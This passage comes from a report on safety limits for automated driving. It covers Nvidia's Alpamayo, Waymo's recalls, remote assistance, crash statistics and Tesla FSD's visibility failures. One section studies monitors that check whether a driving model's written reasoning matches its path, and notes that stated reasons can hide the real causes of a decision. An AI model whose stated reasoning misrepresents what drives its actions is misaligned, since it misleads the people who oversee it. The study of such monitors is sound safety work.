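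Nvidia also drove the model in a test car on city streets and reports that it needed no human intervention, but does not give the distance or the number of trips. All of these results come from Nvidia's own tests.

### Two requirements for the text

A written reason could help distinguish a lorry making a delivery from one waiting at a red light, which formulas for safe distance can't do. If the model writes that it is passing the lorry because the lorry is parked, a checker could compare that reason with the traffic light. Engineers could also write limits for named manoeuvres. Alpamayo's list of decisions includes an "out-of-lane nudge", which means briefly crossing the lane line to get round a blockage, and a rule could permit this only on certain streets.

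For this to work, the text has to match the path. A ban on the out-of-lane nudge is useless if the model writes "keep lane" and crosses the line anyway. The text also has to give the real causes of the decision, which it can fail to do even when it matches the path. Suppose the model writes "slow down because the light is red" and the car slows down at a red light, but the model has actually learned to brake whenever the car in front brakes. The text matches the path and the scene, so every check passes until the car reaches a red light with no car in front of it.

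Nvidia's experiments with the rewards, on a small version of the model, show that good explanations don't automatically match the driving.

| Training | Grade for reasoning (0 to 5) | Match between text and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
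| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved but matched the path less often. Adding a reward for matching fixed this but did not reduce close encounters. Those became much rarer only with the safety reward, which penalises dangerous paths directly.

The evidence on whether the stated reasoning affects the path is mixed. Yu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers altered the written reasoning of several driving models. The changes affected Alpamayo 1.5's path but had no effect on that of another model, ORION. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, evaluated Alpamayo models and, according to Yu and colleagues' summary, found that reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Even when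 the text influences the path, it may leave out the main reason for it.

### A monitor that compares text and path

Checking whether the text matches the path is easier, because both are available while the car is driving. Yu and colleagues tested this in a study published in August 2026 and later revised. For the revised version, they collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, in AlpaSim. They chose the pairs for variety, so the results don't show how common each error is in ordinary driving.

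They first assessed each text without looking at the path. A text counted as reliable if the camera images supported its reasons, the manoeuvre it described was safe, and the reasons justified the manoeuvre. Fifty texts, a third of the total, failed, and 43 of them made claims that the images didn't support. One described keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes and 3 of the 8 about yielding.

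The researchers then compared the 100 reliable texts with their paths and found that 26 of the paths did not match. They built three kinds of monitor to find these mismatches. The simplest matches phrases in the text to actions in the path, much as Nvidia's training reward does. Another gives the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, which scores the match from 1 to 5 and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. The third, the lane-aware monitor, also gives the language model the path's position relative to the lane on a detailed map. This position matters on bends. In one case, the driving model wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and within the lane the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

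| Monitor and scoring model | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matching pairs) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 3.75 s |
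| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 0.10 s |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the best result, with a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among the timed versions that use a scoring model, only Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, came close to the driving model's rate of ten plans a second. It also raised the most false alarms of the lane-aware versions. Requiring two alarms in a row from the Qwen version raised the share of its alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

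Nvidia used a similar program to get its figure of 0.85 for text that matches the path, so the poor score for phrase matching casts some doubt on that figure too. But Yu and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's program from its description, and the original may work better.

Mismatches were a useful but unreliable warning of danger. Of the 26 paths that didn't match their text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The other 19 were safe, so even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would mostly interrupt safe driving. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text.

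The largest gap is in the pairs left out of the monitor tests. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the original 150 pairs, 8 came with unreliable texts, which the researchers removed by hand. Nobody can do that in a moving car, so the monitor is known to catch 7 of the 17. The alarms also didn't change what the simulated car did, so the study can't show whether acting on them would prevent crashes. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone.

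### A cyclist at a crossing

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h, and a cyclist is about to cross its lane 20 metres ahead. The cyclist will enter the lane in two seconds and leave it one second later. The model writes "yield to the cyclist", but the path it plans has the car accelerating at 1 m/s². The car would reach the crossing point after 2.2 seconds, at about 37 km/h, and hit the cyclist.

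The monitor can catch this, because a car that is yielding shouldn't speed up through the crossing. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it must start braking within about 1.1 seconds to stop before the crossing point. A check that takes 0.1 seconds leaves enough time, even if the monitor waits for a second alarm, but one that takes 3.75 seconds ends after the collision.

The alarm shows only that the text and the path don't match. If the cyclist has stopped and waved the car through, the path may be right and the text wrong, and braking would be unnecessary. The monitor can't detect this, because its input doesn't include the positions of other road users. For the same reason, it can't reliably check "keep distance". In one of the study's false alarms, a car behind a slower vehicle sped up gently from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s, and the monitor flagged it as getting too close.

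Now suppose the model misses the cyclist. It writes "accelerate, since the crossing is clear" and outputs the same path as before. The same collision happens, but there is no alarm, because the model's mistake is now in the text too and the text agrees with the path.

A separate distance check would reject the path in both cases, provided that its sensors detect the cyclist. A conventional stack with its own perception would also reject it, if the selector relies on that stack. The text adds most when the model has interpreted the scene correctly but planned a path that doesn't fit that interpretation. Training that rewards a match between text and path may make such cases less informative, because the reward is the same whether the model changes the path to fit the text or the text to fit the path.

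There is no evidence either way for the double-parked lorry. Yu and colleagues' 150 pairs contain no out-of-lane nudge, because Alpamayo rarely or never described one.

### GM's Compound AI

General Motors puts explicit constraints into the learned system instead of running a second stack. Agarwal (2026), the company's director of onboard autonomy, describes the design in *Compound AI*. Shared networks process the sensor data, and further components turn the result into a human-readable map and list of moving objects. The path generator uses both this output and the networks' internal data. During training, explicit terms penalise collisions and crossing boundaries. On the road, guardrails check each path against physics, the drivable area and safety margins.

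Agarwal argues that guardrails around a pure end-to-end model improve safety but leave engineers unable to inspect or validate what happens inside it. A readable list of objects is also easier to check than a sentence. If the list puts a cyclist 20 metres ahead, radar can confirm the distance, and a formula can use it directly.

But the path generator also receives the internal data, so it doesn't have to rely on the list. The list can be correct while the path depends on something else, just as a written reason may not be the real one. The list and the path also come from the same sensor networks, so they can share blind spots. GM intends to use the architecture for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, with a different ODD and validation standard for each product. Agarwal gives no test results for any of them.

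## Waymo: a validation layer and three recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines learned models with readable outputs and explicit checks, as General Motors does. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. US law requires Waymo to report safety defects publicly, so outsiders can see some of the situations its limits didn't cover.

### Learned models with a separate check

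Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large model whose parts exchange information in two forms. One is embeddings, long lists of numbers that the model learns to use during training and that people can't read. The other is structured output, which consists of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Engineers train all the parts together, as in an end-to-end system, but other software can test the structured output while the car is driving.

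Two components interpret the scene. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. The slower one is a vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving data. It is meant for rare scenes where meaning matters more than geometry. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a distance check would let the car pass, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

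A second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and inaccurate at estimating positions, so Waymo uses them only for "hints". It gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision site.

A decoder takes the output of both components, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. A separate validation layer then checks every path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo says this layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

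That phrase suggests fixed rules like those in SafetyNet, but Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It is hard to build such a checker without some learning. A formula can test whether a path demands more grip than the tyres have, but no formula can work out from camera images whether a school bus is flashing its lights or a row of cones has closed a lane, and the path's legality may depend on these facts. But engineers liked the Simplex design because the checker was simple enough to verify. A checker that uses learned models can fail in a novel situation for the same reasons as the planner, and engineers can only estimate how often by testing it.

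It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but wrote in its December 2025 post that the decoder that generates the path also generates signals for validating it. If the layer relied only on those signals, it would share the planner's mistakes about the scene. Neither post specifies the layer's other inputs, what the car does after a rejection or how often the layer rejects a path.

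Waymo's testing tools have a similar weakness. The company builds its driving software, its simulator and the Critic, a program that searches driving logs for bad behaviour, from the same underlying model. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But because the Critic and the driving software share a model, they could still overlook the same things. Complaints from passengers, police and schools provide an outside check.

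### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar at the ...". These systems have no readable stages between sensors and steering. He argues that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a wrong action, whereas a chatbot user can ask for another answer. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post defines the safety bar or gives test results, so outsiders can't check the claim.

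Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, take the opposite view, that a model that learns from more data will handle the variety of real roads better than one that depends on structure written by people. This view deserves to be taken seriously because a planner that depends on a list of objects can't use details that the list leaves out.

Existing tests are inconclusive. All seven learned planners in Fail2Drive did worse on the changed routes, but researchers had trained them in a simulator, on far less varied data than a large commercial fleet can record. To show that their models do better, Tesla or Wayve would need results from comparable tests in situations the models had not seen.

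The two sides are also closer than they appear. Waymo recommends fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors", and it trains its components together. But it insists on keeping the readable outputs, the separate check, the detailed maps, and the lidar and radar.

Each company would profit if its view prevailed. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with more than 15 years of testing and be harder for newer rivals to meet. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so a lidar requirement would be very expensive for it. Wayve's software is easier to sell if carmakers believe it can work in a new city without years of local preparation.

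### School buses

A recall can consist of a software update or a restriction on use, without a garage visit. Waymo owns all the cars in the three recalls below and makes these changes itself. It must still file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA publishes these reports, but Waymo supplies the account of events in them.

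| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall number | 25E084 | 26E026 | 26E035 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Affected systems | Software released from 20 August 2025 until the fix of 5 November | March 2022 to 20 April 2026 | March 2022 to 19 May 2026 |
| First event in the report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

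None of the three reports mentions the validation layer, so they give no evidence on whether it approved the cars' paths, rejected them or had no rule that applied.

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on before it switched off the lights or retracted the arm.

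The aim of yielding to school buses had come into conflict with the aim of not holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes school buses. While a Waymo car was yielding to a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off to clear the road. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, but the August release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as in the way when it should have stayed where it was.

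This case weakens the argument that an unchanged part of a modular system keeps its safety record. The existing feature for priority vehicles became dangerous once another part of the software gave it different predictions. Engineers could have found the new predictions more accurate on average and still missed the effect on school buses.

The missing limit was an unconditional hold, under which a car that has stopped for an active school bus may not move until the signals end. This rule is easier to write than one for crossing the centre line because it needs few exceptions, but the car still has to recognise the signals. Waymo's final remedy reordered the car's priorities so that it no longer moves off to avoid obstructing someone when it should be waiting for a school bus.

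Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept driving. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children getting off, and passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

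In October, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such events to the behaviour described in the recall. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. By then it had received 12 citations for the behaviour, though no car had hit anyone.

The report lists no interim restriction, although Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, even though the district had recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Some of the cars in those incidents may not yet have had the fix,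 since the installation took until 17 November.

The district's restriction would have been easy to set and check, because it needs only the schools' locations and timetables. But it would have missed some bus stops, since buses often pick up children far from any school.

The violations continued into 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. A lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than a lack of violations, though, because violations can go unnoticed or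 uncited.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Transport Topics places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving.

So the car had detected the hazard but lacked a limit that would have made it stop. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests this gap had existed for years, whereas the school-bus fault came from a single release.

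Slowing down is sensible while a car identifies what is ahead. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 10 metres from 20 mph. Slowing down helps only if the car stops when it can't confirm that the water is shallow, because a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

A rule to stop at any water deeper than a fixed limit is hard to apply because cameras and lasers detect the water's surface, not the road under it. A car could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water with the height of the road on its map, but if the map misses a 20-centimetre dip, the estimate will be 20 centimetres too low. The map also can't show whether the flood has washed away the road surface. A car that stops whenever the depth is uncertain will stop for many harmless puddles, and on a 40 mph road in heavy rain, each unnecessary stop risks a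 collision from behind.

Waymo's interim restriction avoids this problem by keeping cars away from water they would otherwise have to judge. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) through weather controls and map changes, to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. But this requires predicting where the water will be, and the restriction in the report covers only higher-speed roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restriction had apparently not been enough.

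When Waymo filed its report in May 2026, it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy. The interim changes restrict where and when the cars drive, but they don't affect what a car does if it meets floodwater anyway, for instance when a blocked drain floods a road that has never flooded before.

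### Freeway construction zones

The events that led to the third recall began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

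NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report doesn't break down the seven cars by cause, although the distinction matters for setting a limit. Better recognition won't stop a car from crossing the line if it already detects the cones but rates another hazard as more dangerous.

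An absolute ban on crossing a line of cones would go too far. If a lorry swerves towards the car, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go. A workable limit has to specify how serious a hazard must be to justify crossing the cones, and require the car to slow down and find a way out once it is inside the zone.

Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed. A passenger in San Francisco told CBS News that in May his car went past construction signs and lights and sped up, with police in pursuit. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 16 metres from 25 mph. If a worker steps out 50 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time, regardless of why the cars entered the zone.

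The final remedy includes updated software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo can accept more false alarms for slowing than for stopping on a freeway, because the consequences of a mistake are usually less serious. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June.

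The problem came back within five months. On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the new incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures.

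Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and that it had also stopped freeway service in other states. It must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles to get the ban lifted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The ban is an unusually clear limit, because anyone with a map can tell whether a car is on a freeway. The condition for lifting it is much harder to check, because a hundred successful passes through construction zones would be weak evidence that the cars could handle the next one if its cones were arranged differently.

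On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet involved at 4,488 vehicles. One recall again concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed.

The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. As with the school bus, the car must hold its position until someone releases it. A checker that looks only at the current scene can't enforce this. The software has to remember the officer's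 order, because an officer who disappears behind a van for two seconds hasn't withdrawn it.

Waymo finished updating the cars for this second recall on 6 November, before filing it. The company gave police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model is for, but neither news report identifies the component that failed.

### Remote assistance and the Austin school bus

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can send a query to a remote assistant. The assistant provides some of the judgement that a supervising driver would, but sees only what the car transmits and usually learns of a problem only when the car sends a query.

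An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the school-bus fix, shows how this can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining it as case HWY26FH007 and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still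 out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

The answer was wrong, since the bus had its signals on. But the NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the agency does. The NTSB's account also doesn't explain why the assistant answered as they did. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, seen a poor one, or had too little time, or Waymo's procedure may have given too much weight to one reply. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

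Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* gives a different version, in which the car stopped behind the bus and the assistant confirmed that no children were present. In the NTSB's account, the car faced the bus and sent a query about the signals. The difference matters because the law requires drivers to wait for the signals, whether or not they can see a child.

Even if assistants answer correctly 98% of the time, their "No" answers can be wrong much more often than 2% of the time. Suppose a car's software puts the probability that a school bus's signals are active at 90%, and the car asks an assistant whether they are. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" 98 times. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, and if the car drives on after every "No", it will pass an active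 school bus about 16% of the times it does so.

The numbers are invented, and the NTSB doesn't report how confident the car was. But the calculation gives engineers a limit they can set. When the car is stationary and its sensors strongly suggest a bus with active signals, one contrary reply from an assistant shouldn't be enough to let it proceed. The car could send the question to a second assistant, although both might misread the same blurred video. It could also wait until the bus moves off, which usually takes a minute or two.

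This case also shows why fixing one cause may not stop the violation. The recall addressed cars moving off because their software determined that they were in someone's way. In Austin, the car requested help, received a wrong answer and then moved off. A rule that puts staying stopped above getting out of the way won't help if the software has determined that there is no active school bus to stop for.

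### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut the power in part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics reports that they blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. These figures may be unreliable, because the Head Topics article also contains errors about the Austin bus, but CBS News also lists the power cut among the fleet's problems in the city.

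California law requires drivers to treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop and take turns. The difficulty is that other drivers may not stop, may not know whose turn it is or may wave one another through. A car that can't detect whether the light has failed, or whether another driver is giving way, has a reason to wait or request help.

If many cars request help at once, remote assistance can break down even if every assistant gives good answers. As a rough example, suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally sends one request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 500 requests an hour, enough to keep about four assistants busy. Now suppose that during a power cut each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and sends a request each time. The fleet then sends 12,000 requests an hour, which would need 100 assistants. Twenty assistants could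 answer only 2,400 an hour. Cars waiting for a reply block the junctions, and the traffic they hold up makes the remaining junctions harder to interpret.

A fleet operator can't estimate this risk from how often a car needs help on an average day, because a single event can make many cars need help at once. A storm or a large public gathering could also do this. Engineers can reduce the number of requests by letting cars handle clear cases on their own, and can keep some assistants in reserve, but they also need a rule for when to withdraw the cars.

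The power cut also exposes a weakness in how engineers define a minimal risk manoeuvre. They assess the risk of one car stopping in its immediate surroundings. Other drivers can get round a single car stopped at a junction, but dozens of stopped cars can block the streets that fire engines need. A fleet therefore needs its own limits, such as a cap on how many cars may wait in one district, or an instruction to park clear of junctions as soon as an outage begins.

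### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo answers criticism of such incidents with its crash record. In December 2025, it claimed a "more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared to human drivers" over well over 100 million miles. That month, its chief safety officer told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which would be a reduction of about 92%.

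Such a comparison sets the number of crashes per mile driven against the rate for human drivers on similar roads. The December post does not give the number of crashes, the human benchmark or a confidence interval. The number of crashes matters because serious ones are rare. The table shows how uncertain the same ten-fold reduction would be for different counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly.

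| Serious crashes in the fleet | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 90% | 64% to 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 30 | 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

Even with only two crashes, the fleet would be doing considerably better than the benchmark. So if the benchmark is fair, a large reduction in serious injuries is hard to explain by luck alone. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because 200 million miles is still short of the 250 million that a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that it beats the US average.

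Choosing a fair benchmark is harder than calculating the interval. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the human figures need the same mix of roads as the fleet's. People often don't report minor collisions, which can make human drivers look safer than they are. But the human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a fleet can be much better than that average without being better than a sober driver in a new car.

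Waymo's restrictions also affect the comparison with human drivers. When the company keeps its cars off roads that may flood, its record no longer includes those miles, while people still drive on those roads in the rain. Waymo's ban from freeways will change its mix of roads again. Keeping cars out of danger makes passengers safer, but a lower crash rate after such a restriction isn't evidence that the software drives any better.

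Independent analysis is limited. The Los Angeles Times examined federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

A crash rate also doesn't show whether the car drove with enough care. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Head Topics reports that the child had minor injuries and that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. At that speed, the car would have passed a check against the speed limit. NHTSA is investigating whether it should have gone more slowly near a school at drop-off time. The same question arises when deciding how much a car should allow for a child hidden behind a parked vehicle.

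Most of the behaviour in the recalls doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from its cars entering closed freeway lanes. If a car passes a stopped school bus and no child steps out, the crash rate stays the same. The cars can therefore injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children.

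Waymo also told Axios that its November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling encounters with school buses. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, and people committed the vast majority of them. But there are also far more human drivers. If Waymo cars accounted for 20 of 4,000 violations, or 0.5%, they would be better than average only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Testing Waymo's claim would require counting those encounters as well as the violations.

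## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: the driver as the limit

Tesla relies much less than Waymo on restricting where its cars can drive. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company could keep its fleet off certain roads the same day. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system for privately owned cars that attempts most driving tasks on most roads. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who view the system favourably, the driver picks a destination and switches it on, and the car steers, accelerates, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions all the way there.

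They also report that version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of written driving rules with a single neural network trained on data from Tesla's fleet. The driver therefore supervises behaviour that nobody programmed explicitly. A cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention, and the car warns the driver when it detects a problem.

Mercedes' motorway function has a much smaller ODD, and a computer can use a map and a speedometer to check that the car is on a permitted road and within the function's top speed. Tesla advertises the lack of such limits. In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the company says FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". This wider scope makes FSD more useful, but it leaves the driver to handle errors that a smaller ODD would have prevented.

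If the system makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a share *m* of them, the crash rate is *e* × *m* per mile, assuming every uncorrected error ends in a crash.

While a person is the backup, better software doesn't bring a proportional gain in safety, because the driver becomes less attentive as errors become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. That gives one crash per 100,000 miles. Tesla then improves the software a hundredfold, to one error every 10,000 miles. The driver now sees an error about once a year, relaxes, and misses one in 20. The crash rate only halves, to one per 200,000 miles.

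### Cameras that degrade without warning

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later. In October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. The evaluation began with that death and three other crashes, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It closed PE24031 and continued the work as an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). In July 2026 the agency still called the defect "alleged".

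Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when poor visibility impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. The investigation concerns this software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings with late or missing alerts. In each of those crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

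The limit here amounts to a rule that the driver must take over when the cameras can't see far enough. The car has to estimate how far they can see from the same images that glare or fog has spoiled. A stationary car hidden by thick fog produces the same image as fog with no car in it. If the software doesn't recognise the fog, the car keeps its speed, and the driver, seeing no alert, has less reason to intervene. A speed cap doesn't have this weakness, because a speedometer still works when the car is going too fast.

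Radar could help, since it works in fog and glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against it in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, saying the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. That may be true in clear weather. But radar can be a useful check on the cameras without being better than they are, as long as it keeps working in conditions where they don't.

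Tesla has also claimed that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature. Even if the technique works, dust and fog are a separate problem because they block some of the light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla started developing an update to the detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, but Tesla did not say it would have prevented them. NHTSA says it is also concerned about the updated version, and it is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. It suspects that the count is too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying every crash with FSD engaged.

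### A speed limit for poor visibility

NHTSA has asked Tesla how far away its cameras can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, engineers could set a more useful limit than an alert. If the cameras can reliably detect a stationary car at a distance *R*, and the system responds after a time *t* and brakes at a rate *b*, its speed *v* must satisfy

*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *R*.

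Suppose *t* is half a second and *b* is 4 m/s². A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 127.5 metres to stop. If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, the car has to slow to 20 m/s. It would then travel 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking.

The hard part is still *R*, which can change within seconds in drifting dust. The car could estimate it from objects with known positions, such as mapped road signs or regularly spaced lane markings. If it normally detects markings at 120 metres and now loses them at 60, that is evidence that visibility has dropped, and the car doesn't need to identify fog to use it. This wouldn't work on an unmapped road with no markings, but there the car could assume a short distance and drive slowly.

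### Alerts and takeover times

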